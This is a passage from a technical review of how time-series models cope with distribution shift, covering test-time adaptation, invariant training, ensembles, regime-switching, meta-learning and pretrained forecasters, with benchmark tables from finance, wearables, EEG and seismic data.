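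With these settings, the network would adapt slowly at the start of a crash. The 64 input windows overlap heavily and together span 159 trading days. Ten days into a crash, crash days make up less than 1% of the batch. Even if returns had become five times as volatile, their standard deviation across the batch would have risen by only about 10%.

The share of days with the correct direction was:

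| Version | SPY | QQQ | EUR/USD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.516 |
| Refreshed statistics | 0.498 | 0.525 | 0.520 |
| Gradient updates | 0.512 | 0.463 | 0.516 |

With about 1,500 test days, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two versions depends on how often they disagree, and is about 1.4 points if they disagree on 30% of days. All the differences on SPY and EUR/USD are smaller than that. On QQQ, the 2.2-point gain from refreshing is only about one and a half standard errors, but the 4-point loss from gradient updates is nearly three, so it is the only change in accuracy that is hard to attribute to chance.

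The table also doesn't include a model that always predicts "up". Such a model would have beaten every version on SPY if the fund rose on more than 51.2% of days.

Wu and colleagues also compared the versions' losses with Diebold–Mariano tests, which check whether the average difference in daily loss could be chance. A negative statistic means that the adapted version had the lower loss:

| Compared with no adaptation | SPY | QQQ | EUR/USD |
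|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed statistics | −2.78 | −2.29 | +4.35 |
| Gradient updates | +6.81 | +8.94 | −0.11 |

The paper describes the refreshed version as significantly better on EUR/USD, but it reports a statistic of +4.35, which means significantly worse under its own convention. Either the sign or the description is wrong, so this result supports neither conclusion.

On SPY, refreshing significantly lowered the loss, although accuracy fell slightly, from 0.504 to 0.498. Gradient updates gave the highest accuracy but a much higher loss. A change mainly in the network's confidence could explain both patterns. Moving probabilities towards 50% reduces the loss on mistakes without improving predictions of direction, whereas lowering entropy moves probabilities away from 50%. The comparison is loose because the accuracy figures come from a run whose absolute values, as Wu and colleagues note,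 differ from those of their other experiments.

Refreshing also did better in their trading simulation, but partly because that version took more risk. On SPY, the annual return rose from 3.3% to 7.9% while volatility rose from 4.6% to 9.6%, so return per unit of volatility rose only from 0.72 to 0.83. They call these simulations purely illustrative.

They also forecast a series of electricity-transformer readings to which they had added artificial shifts. This was a regression task. Their table of results gives one version for each shift:

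| Shift | Version shown | Mean absolute error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift in mean and variance | No adaptation | 0.22 | −0.31 |
| Bursts of noise | Gradient updates | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Switches in the seasonal pattern | Refreshed statistics | 1.26 | −20.80 |

The table never gives results for two versions under the same shift, so it can't show which version works better. The claim that gradient updates work best under gradual drift is based on a plot of errors over time. Structural switches were by far the hardest case. This is consistent with how the method works, because Wu and colleagues built the switches to change the seasonal pattern but not the overall mean, so updating the mean can correct little.

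They recommend refreshing the statistics by default and adding gradient updates only when validation supports them. Their results support the warning about gradient updates better than the claim that refreshing helps.

### Tests on body and brain signals

Adaptation is easier to assess on sensor data than on market data. *Learning Compositional Transferability of Time Series for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes test-time adaptation as rarely studied for time-series classification, but two broad comparisons appeared in 2026.

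Zhou, Xie and Jie (2026), in *Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition*, trained a convolutional network on one person's movement data and used it on another's. The shift is therefore between people, but they kept the test data in time order, as a device would receive them. They compared eight existing methods and their own, SIGHT. The scores are macro F1 in per cent (the average F1 over all activities), averaged over six pairs of people in each dataset:

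| Method | HARTH | CAPTURE-24 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.9 | 41.4 |
| Tent | 68.5 | 41.3 |
| OFTTA | 67.1 | 41.3 |
| RoTTA | 67.0 | 40.9 |
| SAR | 60.1 | 28.8 |
| NOTE | 55.7 | 37.8 |
| COA-HAR | 47.2 | 31.8 |
| ACCUP | 23.7 | 18.4 |
| OATTA | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| SIGHT | 76.7 | 48.8 |

Four of the eight existing methods did worse than no adaptation on HARTH, and seven did on CAPTURE-24. Tent's small average gain on HARTH came almost entirely from two of the six pairs, and its scores on those two varied widely between runs.

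ACCUP's result is surprising because its developers designed it for time series. *Augmented Contrastive Clustering with Uncertainty-Aware Prototyping for Time Series Test Time Adaptation* (2025) introduced it with tests on activity recognition, machine faults and sleep stages. The order of the data may explain part of the failure. Many tests of adaptation shuffle the data, so each batch mixes classes, whereas a real stream can contain the same activity for minutes. The comparison did not run ACCUP on both shuffled and ordered data, so unsuitable settings could also be responsible.

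The two methods that clearly helped, OATTA and SIGHT, both use the fact that activities persist. SIGHT multiplies the network's probabilities by a prior expectation $\pi_t$ and rescales the result to sum to 1. The expectation is

$$\pi_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,q_{t-1} + \lambda_t\,\rho_t ,$$

where $q_{t-1}$ is the previous adjusted prediction and $\rho_t$ favours the activities towards which the internal features are moving. The weight $\lambda_t$ is close to 0 when the new features match the previous activity, and grows as they depart from it.

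Suppose the last prediction was 90% sitting and 10% walking, and the network now gives 45% sitting and 55% walking. If the features have barely changed, $\lambda_t$ is near 0 and the adjusted prediction is 88% sitting. If they have changed enough for $\lambda_t$ to be 0.6, and $\rho_t$ gives walking 80%, the adjusted prediction is 57% walking. A market's direction hardly persists from one day to the next, so this method would help little there.

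Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, tested Tent, SHOT and T3A on brain signals. T3A leaves the network unchanged and replaces the weights for each class with the average features of recent inputs that the model confidently assigned to it. The benchmark covers four pretrained networks and five datasets, with shifts between patients, datasets and devices but not over time. The hardest shift was from electrodes on the scalp to electrodes in the ear, for classifying sleep stages. Changes in balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) were, in percentage points:

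| Network | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | −6.4 | −6.5 | +4.8 |
| TFM-Tokenizer | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| REVE-Base | −3.2 | −1.8 | +3.7 |
| REVE-Large | −1.8 | −6.8 | +2.2 |

Tent and SHOT, which use gradient steps, also lowered performance in most of the other tests. Only T3A raised balanced accuracy on average in all three settings of the benchmark, and its largest gain was 18.9 points, for one network on seizure detection. But it lowered performance on a dataset of normal and abnormal recordings. On the ear data, it changed weighted F1, which gives common sleep stages more weight, by only −0.9 to +1.8 points. It may therefore have improved results on the rare stages partly by worsening them on the common ones.

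Larger batches did not make the gradient methods reliable. Lee and colleagues suggest that these methods disturb what the network learned in pretraining, but did not test this explanation.

### Features that hold across periods

An analyst can train a model for stability before a shift occurs, instead of adapting it afterwards. Invariant risk minimisation learns features for which the same final classifier is best in every training period, in the hope that a relation that held in several different periods will also hold in the next.

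In the earlier 500-day example, a rise today made a rise tomorrow slightly more likely on ordinary days and slightly less likely during the crash. Invariant training would reject today's return as a feature because its relationship to tomorrow's direction changed. The classifier would no longer be misled in a crash, but it would also lose its 52% accuracy on ordinary days. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) makes a related theoretical argument that relying only on invariant features can raise the upper bound on error in the new setting.

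Ordinary training on all periods pooled together can favour a rule that fails badly in some of them. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two rules. One has an error rate of 0.3 everywhere, and the other has 0 in half of the settings and 0.5 in the rest. Pooled training picks the second because its average error rate is 0.25. If the settings where it does badly were crises, the second rule would still have the lower average error as long as crises made up less than 60% of the deployment window. A user who needs to avoid being wrong half the time in a crisis would prefer the first rule.

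In experiments, ordinary training has been hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites work by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which no method designed for shift outperformed carefully tuned ordinary training by more than 1% on image benchmarks. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) adapted such methods to ten time-series benchmarks, including brain recordings and device sensor data. Both ordinary training and the adapted methods left much room for improvement.

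Concept drift has received less attention than covariate shift. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* describes research on concept drift in time series as limited. Many of the evaluations the survey lists use simulated data or labels predicted by a model, which are weak evidence about real changes in the relation between input and label.

### Ensembles and regime-switching models

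An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging their probabilities. This reduces errors that differ between the models but not errors they share. If each of $M$ models has error variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the variance of the average is

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{M}\right).$$

Averaging ten models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 reduces the error variance by only 18% compared with a single model. Models trained on the same outdated window learn the same patterns, so adding more of them helps little after a shift.

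Training the members of an ensemble on different periods makes their errors more varied, and the analyst can then give more weight to whichever member has done best recently. This weighting requires prompt labels and a strong signal. With market classifiers, a crash would usually end before the analyst could tell from the scores which member was best.

A regime-switching model uses the inputs to choose between its members. James Hamilton applied this kind of model to business cycles in 1989. A classifier built this way weights the prediction for each regime $r$ by the current probability of that regime:

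$$P(\text{up} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{up} \mid x, r).$$

For example, a market might have calm spells that last 500 days on average and crises that last 50, with daily returns that have a standard deviation of 1% in calm spells and 5% in crises. Each day, the model takes the previous day's regime probabilities, adjusts them for the chance of a switch, and uses Bayes' rule to update them with the new return. If the probability of a crisis was 1% yesterday, a 4% fall today raises it to 84%. A 1% move tomorrow would then lower it to about 60%.

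If the calm classifier gives a 55% chance of a rise and the crisis classifier gives 40%, the combined prediction after the 4% fall is about 42%. The model reacts within a day and needs no new labels because volatility is visible in the returns themselves.

The crisis classifier is hard to learn because there are only a few past crises to train on, and it works only if the next crisis resembles them. The two-regime model that Capponi and colleagues tested did worse over the full period than always predicting a return of zero.

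### Meta-learning

Meta-learning trains a network to adapt quickly from a few labelled examples. It treats each past condition as a separate task. One such method, Reptile, starts from shared weights $\phi$ and repeats three steps:

1. Pick several tasks at random.
2. For each task, start at $\phi$ and train briefly on a few examples, which gives weights $\theta$.
3. Move $\phi$ part of the way towards the average of these $\theta$.

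The shared weights $\phi$ converge to values that a few training steps can turn into a good model for any of the tasks. A related method, FOMAML, instead updates $\phi$ according to how well the adapted weights perform on further examples from the same task.

Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, tested both on seismic data. The classifier receives five seconds of ground motion and decides whether the recording contains an event such as an earthquake. They added simulated signals to real background noise five times as powerful as the signals. They varied five simulator settings over three levels each, which gave 243 tasks with 420 recordings each.

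Task similarity was measured from the internal features of networks trained on each task. A cluster of 102 similar tasks was then held out for testing, so that these differed systematically from the 141 available for training. Networks trained on the training tasks did much worse on the held-out ones. Another 35 test tasks used recordings of real earthquakes, grouped by signal-to-noise ratio.

The comparison covered four convolutional networks with 389 to 274,017 parameters. One alternative to meta-learning was to train a network normally on all the training tasks together, then fine-tune it on a few labelled examples from the test task. Another was to train a new network from scratch on each test task.

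Meta-learning was usually at least as accurate as ordinary training in the first five rounds of fine-tuning, and it was less prone to overfitting. On the real earthquakes, it matched or beat ordinary training in nearly every condition, and its advantage was clearest when labelled data were scarce. On the simulated test tasks, which method was better depended on network size and the amount of data. With larger networks and more fine-tuning examples, the two methods performed about equally well.

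On the real earthquakes, training from scratch often worked best when each task had plenty of data. Starting from shared weights worked better when each of two training subsets had at most ten recordings per class and there were at least five labelled examples per class for fine-tuning. On the simulated tasks, which resembled the training data more closely, both kinds of shared starting point usually worked better than training from scratch.

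The accuracy comparison may understate meta-learning's practical advantage. Myren and colleagues scored each method at its best point during fine-tuning, which a user without spare labels could not identify. In some settings, ordinary training reached a higher peak accuracy than meta-learning but then became less accurate as fine-tuning continued.

They also tested whether more varied training tasks help. Sampling unusual tasks more often improved results on the real earthquakes but worsened them on the simulated test tasks. In both cases, accuracy was higher when the sampling favoured tasks similar to the test tasks. An analyst preparing for a market crash would therefore want to train on many past crashes, but would still learn little from a few labelled days because the signal is so weak.

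### Pretrained time-series models

A pretrained time-series model learns from a large collection of series from many fields. A user can apply it to a new series without further training (zero-shot use) or fine-tune it on their own data. Most of these models forecast values, but the sign of a forecast return gives a predicted direction, up or down.

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, a paper they revised in November 2026, tested two widely used families, Chronos and TimesFM, on daily American stock returns from 2001 to 2023. They also trained versions from scratch on financial data, starting again each year with only the data available by then. The table gives the share of correct directions in per cent, averaged over the 23 years, for input windows of 5 and 512 days:

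| Model | 5 days | 512 days |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| Chronos, trained on finance only | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | 48.3 | 49.8 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| TimesFM, trained on finance only | 49.9 | 51.1 |

General pretraining gave no advantage over CatBoost, and the pretrained models still did worse after fine-tuning. The financial version of Chronos was slightly ahead with the longer input window. However, a linear regression with a robust loss predicted the direction correctly more than 51.8% of the time at every window length, better than every model in the table.

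With short input windows, the zero-shot models were right less than half the time. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that the models extend recent movements into the future, whereas daily stock returns tend to reverse. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) similarly found that two pretrained forecasters overestimated how long patterns would persist and failed suddenly on artificial series that switched between regimes.

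Average accuracy can hide such failures. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three pretrained models that forecast traffic speed. The typical error was 3 miles per hour overall but reached 11 when traffic was changing between free-flowing and congested. During these changes, intervals meant to contain the true speed 90% of the time did so as little as 55% of the time. Sampling from each sensor's past speeds gave better coverage during the changes but was far less accurate overall.

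Pretrained classifiers can also lose accuracy under shift. The brain-signal networks that Lee and colleagues tested performed well on datasets included in their pretraining but much worse on unfamiliar ones, and the frozen image networks in the school-portrait tests were less accurate on portraits from later years.

Backtests of pretrained models can also be too favourable, because the pretraining data may include the test period. Rahimikia and colleagues warn that this could affect their zero-shot and fine-tuned results, though those models did poorly anyway. *It's TIME* (2026) notes that developers have probably included many public test datasets in pretraining collections, and that the overlap is hard to detect because datasets circulate in several versions under inconsistent names. Removing the test series itself may not be enough. A model pretrained on European share prices up to the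 end of 2020 has already learned from the pandemic crash, so testing it on American prices from March 2020 would not show how it copes with a crash it has never seen.
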